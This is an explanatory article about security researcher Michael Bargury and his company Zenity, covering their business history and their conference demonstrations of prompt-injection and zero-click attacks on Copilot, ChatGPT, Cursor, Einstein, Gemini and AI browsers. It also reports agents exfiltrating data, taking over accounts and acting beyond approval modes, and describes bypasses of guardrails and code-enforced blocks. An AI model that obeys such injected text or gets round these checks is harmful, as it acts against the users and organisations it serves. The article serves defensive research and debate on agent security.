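# Michael Bargury's talks and interviews on the security of AI agents

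## Who is Michael Bargury, and where has he spoken about AI agents?

Michael Bargury is a security researcher and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools and data, so it can take actions such as sending email or changing records, as well as write text. Since 2024 Bargury has warned at conferences, on podcasts and in the press that outsiders can take over the agents companies deploy, and he has supported the warning by demonstrating attacks on products from Microsoft, OpenAI and others. In December 2026 F5, an American company that sells network software and security tools, agreed to buy Zenity.

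### From Microsoft to Zenity

Bargury began his career in the Israel Defense Forces in 2010, first as a data analyst and then as leader of a cyber security team, according to The Org's career profile *Michael Bargury*. He joined Microsoft in 2015 to work on the security of its Azure cloud platform, and took a degree at Tel Aviv University over the next three years. He was a senior architect in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer for cloud security, according to *Michael Bargury*, his biography on the security news site Dark Reading, where he began writing a column in 2022. At Microsoft, he founded and headed product efforts for connected devices, the interfaces programs use to call one another, the code that sets up servers, the company's Dynamics business software, and hardware that shields data while a program works on it. He holds 15 patents in cybersecurity.

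He left to start Zenity in 2021 with Ben Kliger, another former Microsoft employee, who is its chief executive. Before it had anything to do with language models, the company secured "low-code" applications, which office workers assemble from ready-made blocks without programming. For instance, an accountant can build a workflow that copies invoices from a mailbox into a spreadsheet. The workflow then runs with the accountant's access rights, and the security department may never learn it exists. Zenity sold companies a way to find such applications and set rules for them.

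Agents made the old problem larger. An employee who could build a workflow can now build an agent with much the same kind of tool, but the agent's next step depends on what its model has just read, rather than following a fixed sequence. Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) reports that the founders started well before the boom in generative AI, and that their product later became highly relevant to agents. The company's change of business shows in how it was described during 2024. In March and June, Bargury's biographies still said that Zenity secured low-code apps. By 29 October, Zenity (2024) was calling itself "the leader in securing agentic AI". Bargury gave his first big talks on AI assistants between those dates, in August.

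Bargury's work on standards also moved from low-code applications to AI agents. He has been a project leader since 2021 at OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, and he led its Top 10 list for low-code and no-code applications. The work on agents is credited more to his company, Zenity, than to him. Otto (2026), in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*, reports that the company's research arm, Zenity Labs, employs over 30 researchers who study threats, and that it helps to lead OWASP's Top 10 list for agentic applications. Zenity (2026) says it has also contributed to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems maintained by the American research organisation MITRE. Bargury himself introduced TTPs.ai, a similar catalogue for attacks on AI assistants and agents, on the Zenity Labs site. Security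 vendors often help to write such lists, which gives them influence because buyers who check products against a list are using categories that one of the sellers helped to draw up.

### Agents, Copilot and prompt injection

Suppose Dana comes back from holiday and asks an AI assistant to summarise her inbox, which holds forty messages from colleagues and a newsletter from a stranger. The assistant's software combines her request with the text of all the messages and passes it to a language model as a single run of text. The model then writes the summary. Dana's request and the stranger's newsletter carry different authority only to the extent that the model can tell them apart.

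Now suppose the stranger's newsletter includes a request for any assistant reading it to feature it prominently in the summary, and the assistant lists it first. This is a prompt injection, which is text from an outsider that a model treats as an instruction instead of as material to read. The stranger did this without stealing a password, and the software ran as its makers wrote it.

Dana has lost very little here, because she only got a badly ordered summary. The risk grows with what the assistant can do. An assistant that can only write to Dana gives the stranger some influence over what she reads. If it can also search files, send mail and change the calendar, it is an agent, and the same confusion can trigger actions in Dana's name and with her access rights.

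She also made no mistake, since she did not open the newsletter, follow a link in it or approve anything. Ordinary phishing depends on the victim making a mistake, and companies train their staff to avoid this. An attack that succeeds without the victim doing anything wrong is a zero-click attack (Bargury writes "0click"), and training the victim does nothing against it. The attacker still has to place text where the agent will read it, but an email address is often enough to do this. In a blog post that Otto quotes, Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, gives the example of a calendar invitation. The agent processes the invitation, follows the instruction inside it, and exposes files and passwords in the systems it can reach. Anand comments that "every step was permitted, but the intent was not followed". Checking only whether the agent may open a certain file would therefore not stop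 the attack.

Much of Bargury's work concerns Copilot, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. Microsoft 365 Copilot reads a user's work email, chats and files, which makes it similar to Dana's assistant. Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own agents without writing code. Some of those agents are open to the public internet, so a stranger can talk to them directly without sending an email.

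### Appearances from 2024 to 2026

Bargury's interviews in early 2024 were still about his older subject, low-code tools. On 20 March, the Security Champions Podcast, sponsored by the training company Security Journey (2024), ran a 51-minute episode with him on these tools and how organisations can use them safely. Its listeners are mostly software developers and the colleagues who look after security in their teams. In late June, he was on the programme of OWASP's Global AppSec conference in Lisbon, a meeting of application security specialists.

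Bargury turned to AI that August at Black Hat USA in Las Vegas, one of the main conferences where researchers present new attacks to corporate security staff. He broke Microsoft's AI assistants in two talks there, *15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* and *Living off Microsoft Copilot*. He released source code, tools and slides with both, according to the list of his posts in Zenity Labs' *Michael Bargury*. Later that year he spoke at BlueHat, Microsoft's own security conference, on how a large organisation can review the software its employees build for themselves, and wrote the talk up with Don Willits.

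He spoke on both subjects in spring 2025 at RSAC, a large trade conference in San Francisco that draws executives and buyers as well as engineers. *Your Copilot Is My Insider* was about AI assistants as a way into a company, and *Scaling AppSec With an SDLC for Citizen Development* was about software that employees build outside the IT department.

In 2025 he also reached people who would not watch a technical talk. He gave interviews to Security Magazine, which corporate security managers read; Techstrong, a media company for software and operations staff; and Cloud Wars, whose audience buys business software. He spoke at greater length on two podcasts: Resilient Cyber, which Chris Hughes hosts for security practitioners, and YAAP, which covers AI more broadly.

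In August 2025 he returned to Black Hat to present research on zero-click attacks, titled *AI Enterprise Compromise*. Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, described Zenity's demonstration against ChatGPT that year as a first. He also spoke that August at WHY2025, a volunteer-run hacker camp in the Netherlands.

He spoke at RSAC again in March 2026 and at Black Hat in August. On 6 August the Israeli technology site CTech reported zero-click attacks by Zenity Labs on AI browsers, which are web browsers with an agent built in. The attacks affected Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, ChatGPT Atlas and Edge. In two years his targets had widened from one company's assistants to products from most of the well-known companies in the field.

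It is less clear whether Bargury gave his talks on agents at DEF CON, the hacker convention that follows Black Hat in Las Vegas each August. Researchers often give the same talk at both, and the biographies in SANS's *Michael Bargury* and OWASP's *Michael Bargury* include DEF CON among his regular venues. But Zenity Labs credits the two 2024 Copilot talks to Black Hat alone and lists no DEF CON version of any later talk on agents, so Black Hat is the venue to cite for these talks.

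Outside organisations ran all of these conferences and interviews. Bargury also posts his slides, demonstrations and essays on Zenity's website, where the company promotes them. In *BlackHat 2024 in review*, Zenity praised Bargury, its chief technology officer, for "truly breathtaking security research". Hughes, the host of Resilient Cyber, joined Zenity after interviewing Bargury.

### What Zenity sells and what Bargury stands to gain

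Deutscher (2026) explains in *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* that Zenity's software first maps the agents in a company's network and logs how each one is set up, which tools it can use and what data it processes. It then flags weak points, such as an agent that can modify a database it only needs to read. Administrators describe in ordinary language what agents must not do, and a built-in assistant turns the descriptions into rules. While the agents run, the software checks each action against those rules and, if an action breaks one, either blocks it or shuts the agent down. Otto notes that the software can do this only as far as each platform allows, and that agents rarely stay on one platform.

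A company that leaves one of Bargury's talks convinced that outsiders can take over its agents has a reason to buy what he sells. This interest is a reason for care with his claims about how often such attacks happen outside conferences and how much companies should spend on preventing them, since those claims rely more on his own judgement. It matters less for whether a demonstration worked, which the maker of the attacked product can confirm or dispute.

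Investors have backed the same view. Zenity's October 2024 round raised $38 million and took its total funding past $55 million. Microsoft's venture fund, M12, had invested shortly before, so Microsoft then had a stake in the company whose co-founder had attacked Microsoft's assistants at Black Hat. Gordon (2026) reported in *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round* that Zenity raised another $125 million on 3 August 2026. CTech's *Zenity raises $125 million Series C* reports that around $10 million of that went to existing shareholders for their shares rather than to the company, and puts total funding at about $185 million. The round valued Zenity at $500 million, according to Globes, compared with $15 million when its first investors bought in during 2021.

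Four months later, on 3 December 2026, F5 announced that it would buy Zenity. Deutscher reports that the two companies put the price at about $700 million, which F5 will finance with a $500 million loan and its own cash. Globes instead reports a price of $900 million, made up of $750 million in cash and $150 million in F5 stock.

The two figures probably measure different things. F5's is a "cash-free, debt-free" price that excludes the equity meant to keep Zenity's employees, according to EconoTimes' *F5 Plans to Acquire Zenity for Approximately $700 Million* (2026). Such a price covers only the business, and the buyer normally pays extra for the company's cash. Zenity had raised $125 million in August. If the $150 million in stock is largely the equity for employees, Zenity's cash could account for the remaining $50 million. This is an inference, because F5 has not published that sum, but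 the Israeli site News1's *חברת F5 רוכשת את זניטי הישראלית במזומן ובמניות במעל 900 מיליון דולר* (2026) also reaches its total of over $900 million by adding cash, shares and retention pay. About $700 million is the better figure for the price of the company.

Bargury and Kliger each hold 10% of Zenity and will each receive about $100 million in cash and tens of millions more in shares, Globes reports. The cash estimate looks rough, since a tenth of $750 million is $75 million. Regulators still have to approve the sale, which F5 expects to complete by April 2027. F5 expects only $20 million of revenue from Zenity in the financial year of the takeover, according to Deutscher. Even if that figure covers only part of a year, F5 is paying mostly for future demand, which depends on how many companies come to share Bargury's view of their agents.

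## What did his conference demonstrations show?

### Black Hat 2024: Microsoft's assistants

Bargury gave two talks at Black Hat in August 2024, each on a different product. Wednesday's talk, *15 Ways to Break Your Copilot*, was about the agents that companies build in Copilot Studio. Schwartz (2024) reports in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* that Bargury showed how developers could unwittingly build agents that leak data or bypass company policy, including the controls meant to stop sensitive data from leaving. Such an agent can reach whatever its builder has connected to it, and anyone the builder lets use it could be an attacker. For example, if a shop connects a customer-service agent to its order database and puts the agent on its website, any visitor could try to get at the orders through the chat window.

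Thursday's talk, *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, was about Microsoft 365 Copilot. In *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’*, Lazzaro (2024) counts five attacks, several of which require the attacker to have already broken into someone's email account. The attacker could then use Copilot to search the company's documents for sensitive information or to write to colleagues in the victim's style. Bargury said a hacker would normally take days to write one convincing email, while Copilot could produce hundreds in a few minutes, according to Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference* (2024).

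An intruder who holds the account can read the mailbox without AI, so speed is much of what Copilot adds here. But Bargury also did two things that the stolen account alone should not allow. Lazzaro reports that Bargury got Copilot to disclose information the account's owner had no permission to see, and Schwartz adds that he could take data out without producing logs.

An outsider could carry out the other attacks just by sending an email. In one, the email presents the attacker's bank details as a supplier's. An employee who later asks Copilot for the supplier's details gets the attacker's account number and may pay into it. Bargury told Schwartz that the false answer still pointed to genuine information the victim had created, so the source shown with it gave no sign that anything was wrong. In another attack, Copilot sends the employee to a phishing site. The employee still has to make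 the payment or visit the site, but does so on the advice of an assistant the company supplied.

Bargury likened this to remote code execution, a very serious software flaw that lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. He meant that an outsider could take over both what Copilot told the user and what it did on the user's behalf, although Copilot ran no code in these attacks.

He had reported the flaws to Microsoft privately before the talks. Phillip Misner, Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response, thanked him and said the company was working with him on them. Misner also said that "post-compromise abuse of AI" carries risks similar to those of other post-compromise techniques, and that ordinary monitoring helps stop it. That is a reasonable response to the attacks from inside a stolen account, but it does not cover the false bank details, which the attacker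 could plant without compromising any account.

Bargury praised Microsoft's efforts even though his attacks had worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot with its security mechanisms in place. He told Schwartz that his team had found ten separate mechanisms, which scanned inputs, outputs and many steps in between.

### Black Hat 2025: six products

A year later, Bargury opened *AI Enterprise Compromise* with the last slide of his 2024 talk and asked whether anything was better. "Well, they've changed — but they're not better", he answered, according to SC Media's *Black Hat* (2025). Many of the products could now take actions as well as answer questions, and companies had connected them to more of their data.

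He shared the stage with Tamir Ishay Sharbat, a threat researcher at Zenity, who presented the attack on Copilot Studio. Their colleague Marina Simakov carried out the attack on Cursor, an AI tool for programmers. Bargury's post about the Salesforce attack, reproduced in The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* (2025), also tags Ofri Nachfolger. The table follows the summary in Bargury's newsletter, *Pwn the Enterprise*, and adds Salesforce's later statement.

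| Product | What the attacker started with | Outcome | Victim's mistake | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The victim's email address | Passwords for software services stolen from Google Drive; control of later conversations | None (zero-click) | Fixed; $1,111 bounty |
| Copilot Studio | An agent open to the internet or to email | Customer database copied out | None (zero-click) | Fixed; $8,000 bounty |
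| Cursor, linked to Jira | A mailbox that turns emails into Jira tickets | Credentials stolen from a programmer's computer | None (zero-click) | "Known issue"; report closed |
| Salesforce Einstein | A public web form | Customers' email addresses replaced | None (zero-click) | Report closed; Salesforce says it fixed the flaw on 11 July 2025 |
| Google Gemini | Ability to send an email or calendar invitation | False payment details or a phishing link | One bad action | Report closed |
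| Microsoft Copilot | Ability to send an email or calendar invitation | A phishing link | One bad action | Report closed |

The zero-click attacks on ChatGPT, Cursor and Einstein required the victim only to use the product in the ordinary way. For instance, a sales representative asked Einstein about recent cases, including one the attacker had submitted. Einstein then changed the contact records, and the company's messages to its customers began to pass through the attacker's mail server. The attack on Copilot Studio required no action by an employee, because the agent answered incoming email by itself.

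An attacker could also take control of Gemini and Microsoft Copilot after the user asked an ordinary question. But the attack caused harm only if the user then trusted the answer and followed a link or paid the wrong account, so Bargury calls these attacks "1click". A careful user can still avoid the harm by checking payment details some other way.

The ChatGPT attack lasted beyond the conversation in which it began. ChatGPT can save notes about a user for later use, and the attacker planted false ones. In one demonstration, the victim later asked for code and ChatGPT recommended a malicious software package.

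Each zero-click attack also depended on how the customer had set up the product. The ChatGPT attack worked only if the user had connected Google Drive, and the Salesforce attack worked only if the customer had turned on a particular optional action. The Cursor attack worked only if Cursor was linked to Jira, a task-tracking system, and was running in a mode that lets it act without asking for approval at each step. Real customers use these settings, but the results do not apply to every customer of those products.

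Sharbat got a Copilot Studio agent to email him the contents of its customer database. Zenity had built the agent as a copy of one that McKinsey, the consulting firm, uses for customer service and that Microsoft had published as an example of what its tool could do. The newsletter describes McKinsey's agent, but SC Media makes clear that Sharbat attacked the copy, so he did not take McKinsey's data. Zenity also searched the internet and found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents that outsiders could reach. *Pwn the Enterprise* does not say how many of them held sensitive data or would have disclosed it.

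OpenAI and Microsoft paid for the reports and blocked the attacks, but the newsletter uses "fixed" to mean only that the particular injection Zenity used no longer works. Bargury doubts that this solves the problem, since an attacker can reword the request. Cursor largely left the matter to its customers, advising them to review each outside connection before installing it and to use only those that carry trusted content.

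Salesforce closed the report with a promise to fix the flaw but gave no date. According to The Decoder, Salesforce told SecurityWeek, a security news site, that it had fixed the flaw on 11 July. The newsletter, which appeared nearly a month later in August, still listed the fix as promised but undated.

The best evidence for Bargury's verdict that things were not better comes from Microsoft Copilot. The kind of attack he had shown against it in 2024 still worked a year later, when it also worked on Gemini. He had also shown in 2024 that agents built in Copilot Studio could leak data, and Sharbat's attack showed that one still could. The 2024 talks had not covered ChatGPT, Cursor or Einstein, so the attacks on those three show that they were weak in 2025 but not whether they had improved.

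### 2026: agents in the browser

Bargury called his 2025 RSAC talk on AI assistants *Your Copilot Is My Insider*. He called his March 2026 talk *Your AI Agents Are My Minions*, which suits products that had moved from giving employees information to carrying out tasks for them. Earlier that month, Zenity (2026) had announced a family of attacks on AI browsers that it named PleaseFix, with Perplexity's Comet as the main example.

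The agent in an AI browser can read pages, fill in forms and click on the user's behalf. Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a page on an untrusted site from reading the bank account open in the next tab. An agent that can both read the untrusted page and operate the bank's page can carry instructions from one to the other. Stav Cohen, who leads AI security research at Zenity, told Notebookcheck in *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (2026) that an AI browser "acts on the Web as your employee", already logged in to that employee's accounts.

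Bargury and Cohen presented the full results for five products at Black Hat on 5 August 2026. At the start, the attacker had no access to any of the victim's accounts and could only put text where the agent would read it. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes each outcome.

The attack on Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, began with an email. When the victim asked for a summary of their inbox, the agent copied out the contents of their Gmail, shared their entire Google Drive with the attacker, and helped the attacker take over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. It did so even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting. Zenity reported this to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic classed the reports as "informative", according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* (2026). In bug-reporting programmes, that label usually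 means that a report is useful but does not need a fix. The attack remained unpatched in August.

With Comet, the attacker sent a calendar invitation and the victim asked the agent to accept it. The agent then read files on the victim's computer and sent them out. If the victim's 1Password extension was unlocked, the attacker could also take over the 1Password account, with every password in it, and lock the victim out. Perplexity responded by blocking the agent from opening local files. Bargury calls this a hard boundary, meaning a limit that ordinary code enforces whatever the model decides. Zenity got past the block twice and reported both routes to Perplexity.

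In one test, a link under a popular social media post led OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, to send phishing messages to the victim's WhatsApp contacts. In another, the browser arranged an Amazon order on the victim's card for delivery to the attacker, despite a restriction meant to stop it from completing purchases. OpenAI received the report in January 2026 and acknowledged it, but SecurityWeek describes this attack too as unpatched in August.

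Nolan (2025) had already reported in December that OpenAI considered some attacks on AI browsers likely to persist. Atlas stopped working on 9 August, four days after the talk. The talk cannot have prompted this, because OpenAI (2026) had given users about 30 days to move. It directed them to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, so its work on agents that use the web did not end with Atlas.

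Google and Microsoft tried to keep Gemini in Chrome and the agent in Edge from reaching programs running on the user's own computer. Zenity reports that it bypassed both blocks quickly. Through these programs, the attacker used Gemini to take control of the machine and Edge to corrupt a database. The attacker also took control of the machine through Comet, which had no such block.

Another group of attacks left false records in the browser, which the agent later trusted. These attacks led Gemini to delete working servers in the victim's cloud account, Edge to leak the victim's browsing history, and Atlas to give the attacker access to private source code. On its page, Zenity promises "zero human intervention" throughout, but it also says that these attacks start with a click by either the user or the agent. When the user clicks, the attack is not zero-click in the sense Bargury used in 2025.

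Zenity told Google and Microsoft about its findings before publishing them, but neither company's reply is public. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some of the five companies issued fixes and others said the behaviour was intended, but it does not name the companies in either group.

Bargury (2026), in *PleaseFix*, the abstract of a talk for the security conference LABScon, calls the browsers' weaknesses "design choices, not vulnerabilities". He therefore agrees with the second group of vendors that the agents work as designed, but disagrees with them about whether anyone should release a product designed that way. He also credits some browsers with "creative engineering" that made the attacks difficult, including fixed filters and steps at which a human must approve an action. He found ways round these defences and worked with the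 vendors to improve them.

Bargury gave a second talk at Black Hat in August 2026, with Ishay Sharbat, on malicious add-ons for agents. According to Zenity (2026), they proposed running each add-on in an isolated environment and judging it by what it does there.

Researchers with no stake in Zenity have reached a similar view of AI browsers. A team at the University of Washington ran a working attack on Atlas in which one website stole information from another site embedded in it. The team also found the conditions for similar attacks in Gemini, Claude and Comet, which is weaker evidence than a completed attack. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. David Kohlbrenner, one of the senior authors, concluded that "browser agents aren't ready for the public".

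### What a staged demonstration can prove

A working demonstration proves that an attack is possible, which is useful when a vendor has said or implied otherwise. For example, a single success against Claude's "ask before acting" mode shows that the mode does not guarantee protection. The vendors' responses also support many of the results. OpenAI and Microsoft would probably not have paid bounties in 2025 for attacks that did not work, and Salesforce and Perplexity confirmed a problem by changing their products. Where the vendor has said nothing in public, as with Google and Microsoft in 2026, the evidence is mainly Zenity's own account and recordings.

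None of these talks includes a success rate. A recording of a successful attack looks the same whether the malicious email takes over an assistant once in every 50 attempts or 49 times in 50. If sent to 1,000 employees who use the assistant, an email with the lower rate would compromise about 20 of them, and one with the higher rate about 980. A company would want to prevent both, but it would need to know which it faced before deciding whether to switch the assistant off immediately. To measure the rate, researchers would have to choose a set of attacks in advance, run each one many times and publish the failures as well as the successes.

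The presenters choose what the audience sees, so it matters how often their attacks failed. SC Media reports that Cursor refused Simakov's first request for secret keys and complied only with a later version. The talk included that refusal, but nobody has published how many attempts the other attacks took. The results also can't be used to rank the products. Zenity used different attacks on different browsers and may have spent longer on some than on others, so a browser with fewer reported failures isn't necessarily safer.

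The demonstrations also cannot show how often criminals use such methods. Lazzaro made this point about the 2024 talks, which she called proofs of concept rather than evidence that hackers were widely using Copilot in these ways. Measuring criminal use requires records of real attacks, but those records can include staged ones. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news reports about AI into incidents, where harm has happened, and hazards, where it might. A machine-written entry, *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches*, classes the PleaseFix research as an incident because Atlas sent the WhatsApp messages, even though those messages were part of a proof of concept by Zenity's researchers.

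## Why does he say AI guardrails fail, and what does he recommend instead?

Guardrails, the safeguards meant to make a model refuse or filter harmful requests, are the usual defense against prompt injection. A company can get them from its model's maker, an open-source project or a security vendor. In a July 2025 essay, Bargury argued that they do not stop a determined attacker. The essay appeared on his own site and as Zenity Labs' *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*. It quotes Jason Haddix, a security tester, who described getting past one client's expensive guardrails in 20 minutes.

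### Why the model's judgement is a weak defence

Bargury's argument starts with the fact that agents read content from strangers, such as emails, calendar invitations, web pages and customer complaints. A company that kept its agents away from this content would lose much of the reason for having agents.

The model then has to work out which parts of this text are instructions. Databases had a similar weakness in the 1990s, when attackers typed commands into website forms and the database behind the site ran them, which is called SQL injection. Programmers learned to trace every path from the form to the database and make sure each one included a step that made the commands harmless. Bargury says nobody can trace paths through a language model this way. A log may show that an agent opened a document and then searched the web, but not whether the document caused the search or whether the search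 included any of the document's contents.

The security writer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan make the same point in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". The software could label the newsletter in Dana's inbox as untrusted, but the label would be more text for the model to interpret.

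Vendors can block attack wordings one at a time, as they did in 2025, but an attacker needs only one that still works. Bargury writes, "Hackers don't care about what happens most of the time". He concludes that any defence that relies on the model's judgement will eventually fail against some input.

How soon an attacker gets past a guardrail depends on how many attempts they get. A company that blocks a sender after one suspicious email allows very few. But an attacker can also rehearse on their own account with the same product, out of the victim's sight, and then send only the version that worked.

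### Persuasion and "gullible" agents

By January 2026, Bargury was describing the problem as persuasion. The show notes for his interview with Keith Shaw that month, Today in Tech's *Why every AI agent can be hacked* (2026), describe prompt injection as persuasion, "not just a technical bug", and call agents "gullible by design". Snyder's *This Week in AI Security* (2026) reports that Zenity's researchers were making the same argument in March.

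The word "injection" suggests a problem like SQL injection, which has a known technical fix, whereas "persuasion" suggests a weakness that a company has to manage. A bank can't make its clerks impossible to deceive, so it trains them to recognise fraud and limits how much each clerk can pay out. In the interview, Bargury similarly advises companies to treat agents like risky insiders and monitor them.

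Schneier and Raghavan used the same word that month in Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, where they call current models "far more gullible than people". Their example is a customer at a drive-through restaurant who orders a burger and asks for the contents of the cash drawer. A human worker would refuse, or at least stop and ask the manager. Schneier and Raghavan think models lack this habit of stopping when something seems wrong, partly because their makers train them to give an answer and to please the user.

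Some security specialists dislike this way of talking. At the Las Vegas conferences in August 2026, Dwayne McDaniel of the security company GitGuardian complained that people treat agents as if they were alive when they are mathematical algorithms, SC Media (2026) reports. The comparison is inexact in places. An attacker can practise on a model in private, whereas a swindler who fails with one clerk may put the whole bank on its guard. But software can switch off an agent's ability to send messages halfway through a task, which an employer can't do to a clerk.

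### Soft and hard boundaries

Bargury divides defences by what enforces them. A soft boundary depends on the model's judgement. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests and giving it standing instructions, which Bargury calls "an imaginary boundary". He also counts filters that use a second model to remove instructions from a document before the agent reads it, because the second model's output is also a statistical judgement. When OpenAI launched an agent with its own web browser in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, listed "robust training" among the safeguards, which Bargury considers another soft boundary.

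Ordinary code enforces a hard boundary, as with Perplexity's block on local files. His essay gives three earlier examples from products his team had tested:

- Salesforce Einstein displayed customer records in a fixed panel without passing them back to the model, so instructions in a record should not have reached it.
- ChatGPT checked the web address of an image before displaying it, which was meant to close one route for leaking data.
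- Microsoft Copilot did not display such images at all.

He added to each example that it would hold "until someone finds a bypass". At Black Hat less than three weeks later, his team presented attacks that got past two of the three. The team took over Einstein through customer records, an attack it had reported to Salesforce before the essay appeared. It also got API keys, which programs use to log in to online services, out of ChatGPT by the route that the address check was supposed to close. The team's only attack on Microsoft Copilot still needed the user to make a mistake. He wrote in the essay that only strict control over where data can go had kept his team from zero-click attacks.

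Hard boundaries fail too, but Bargury says that getting past one requires a software bug, which programmers can find and fix. For some programs, they can prove that no such bug exists. When a model follows a stranger's instructions, there is no bug to fix, because its makers trained it to follow instructions.

Perplexity's block is a good test of this distinction. Zenity got past it twice, but says Perplexity closed one of the gaps on the day it learned of it. That repair was quick and specific, as Bargury's argument predicts. But the abstract for his August 2026 talk, in Zenity's *Black Hat USA*, promises to explain why "code-enforced boundaries beat model training every time". That goes too far, because a rule written in code protects only the routes its author thought of.

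### A worked example

Suppose that Dana's company gives its agent access to customer contracts and lets it send email. All the figures here are illustrative. A filter checks incoming messages for hidden instructions and misses 1% of them. If an attacker sends 100 messages and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

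If a filter caught 99 of every 100 malicious messages, an attacker who sent 10 would have about a 10% chance of getting at least one through, and an attacker who sent 500 would have more than a 99% chance. The filter therefore gives good protection against a single attempt but very little against someone who keeps trying.

Now the company adds a rule in code. Once the agent has opened a customer contract, the mail system blocks its emails to addresses outside the company until the task is over. The attacker may well convince the model to email a contract to a stranger, but the mail system will block the email whether the attacker sends 100 messages or 100,000. The attacker now needs a bug in the rule, a contract that isn't marked as one, or another way out, such as a shared folder that outsiders can open.

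The rule also blocks legitimate work. Dana can't ask the agent to send a customer their own contract or reply with its renewal date. If the agent handles 200 tasks a day and 15 of them need both a contract and an outside email, employees have to finish those 15 by hand. The company could let the agent write the emails and have a person approve them, but an employee who approves 15 emails a day may stop reading them carefully.

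The rule also doesn't cover everything an attacker might want. The agent could still delete contracts, or give Dana the wrong bank details for a supplier. A company would need a separate rule against the deletions. Wrong bank details are harder to block with a rule, because the agent only has to answer a question, which is its job.

### What hard boundaries cost

Bargury concedes that hard boundaries make an agent less useful. "The main issue with hard boundaries is that they nerf the agent", he writes, and he compares them to a surgeon who removes a whole organ as a precaution. Hard boundaries also require full knowledge of the system around the agent, so they work best when a company buys everything from one supplier. Soft boundaries can be applied anywhere, and he accepts that they work most of the time. In one of his own tests, ChatGPT refused to save a false note that he had tried to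 plant through a document, but his team did plant false notes in the attack it presented that August.

He thinks this drawback explains why vendors have been removing hard boundaries. Anthropic was once reluctant to let Claude browse the web, Microsoft used to remove links that Copilot wrote, and OpenAI kept its first web-browsing agent, Operator, in a separate experimental product. By July 2025 all three limits were gone. He blames pressure to win customers, which is plausible, although his essay has no evidence from inside the companies. A year later, in his abstract for LABScon, Bargury described safety training as the main protection in AI browsers. Perplexity's block shows that a vendor will sometimes restore a hard boundary after researchers demonstrate an attack.

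Bargury writes in the essay that "the solution is simple" and then breaks off in the middle of the next sentence, apparently as a joke. The essay's most concrete proposal comes earlier and addresses a problem his team found in 2024, that a document retrieved by Microsoft Copilot could lead it to search the web. Microsoft could have used a separate agent to retrieve documents and given it no way to start a search, so that the agent reading strangers' text couldn't act on it.

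Bargury advises companies that buy agents and can't redesign them to assume that no platform is fully secure, work out which protections are their own responsibility, and monitor what the agents do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, also calls agent security a responsibility shared by developers, the companies that deploy agents, and users. Zenity sells monitoring, so it earns most directly from the advice to monitor agents. Ben Hanson, who leads its field engineers, told SC Media that restricting agents' privileges is not enough and that companies should govern "agency itself". The problem is real, since an agent can do damage using only permissions it needs.

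### Who agrees with him

Two Nvidia researchers, Rebecca Lynch and Rich Harang, gave similar advice at Black Hat on the day of Bargury's 2025 talk. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) lists three rules from Harang. Designers should assume prompt injection, which means planning for attackers to fool the model. They should also assume that an attacker can use anything the model can see. Once untrusted text has entered the system, they should trust nothing the model produces from it. Bargury (2025) posted the article on his own site and called the first rule "a great takeaway". Nvidia's support carries some weight because the company sells the chips that AI runs on and has little to gain from making companies nervous about agents.

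Harang's third rule could also make the rule in Dana's company less restrictive. The mail system could block email to people outside the company only when the agent has read both a contract and something from a stranger during the same task. Dana could then have the agent send a contract to a customer, as long as she asked for it herself and the agent opened no outside mail during the task. This would not help with an agent that answers customers' emails, since every one of its tasks starts with a stranger's text.

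The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency with no product to sell, wants designers to concentrate on fixed limits on what a model can do instead of only trying to keep malicious text away from it. One of Bargury's colleagues cites this view in a Zenity article and recommends deciding on hard boundaries first, then adding soft ones to detect what the hard ones miss. The article also includes an example of detection coming too late. In one run of the attack on Comet, the browser displayed a warning after the files had left the computer.

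Schneier and Raghavan agree with Bargury about today's models but are less certain about future ones. They write that vendors can block particular techniques, but that no general safeguard is possible with current models. They say it is unknown whether anyone could build a model that takes trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel and is immune to prompt injection. For now, they expect a company to get only two of three qualities in an agent: fast, smart and secure. They think a restaurant should choose a fast and secure agent that understands food orders and passes everything else to a manager. This is close to a hard boundary, and it has the drawback Bargury concedes, which is that the agent can do less.

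### Better models and layered defences

In a footnote, Bargury gives the argument against his view, which is that models are improving. He notes that AI companies are trying to build a general intelligence that could solve any problem, including this one, and that scores on tests of soft boundaries are going up. He does not accept this argument, and in *Pwn the Enterprise* he describes "believing AI will solve it" as the wrong way to think about the problem.

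Models have become better at resisting prompt injection. In November 2025 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of strong prompt injections that the security company Gray Swan had developed. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 33.6% of cases with ten attempts and in 63% with a hundred. Rival models of the time did worse, so a vendor's work on its model does make a difference. In September 2026 Anthropic said that the newer Opus 5.5 resists prompt injection better than Opus 5, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic and OpenAI Models Still Attempt Restricted Actions in Safety Tests* (2026).

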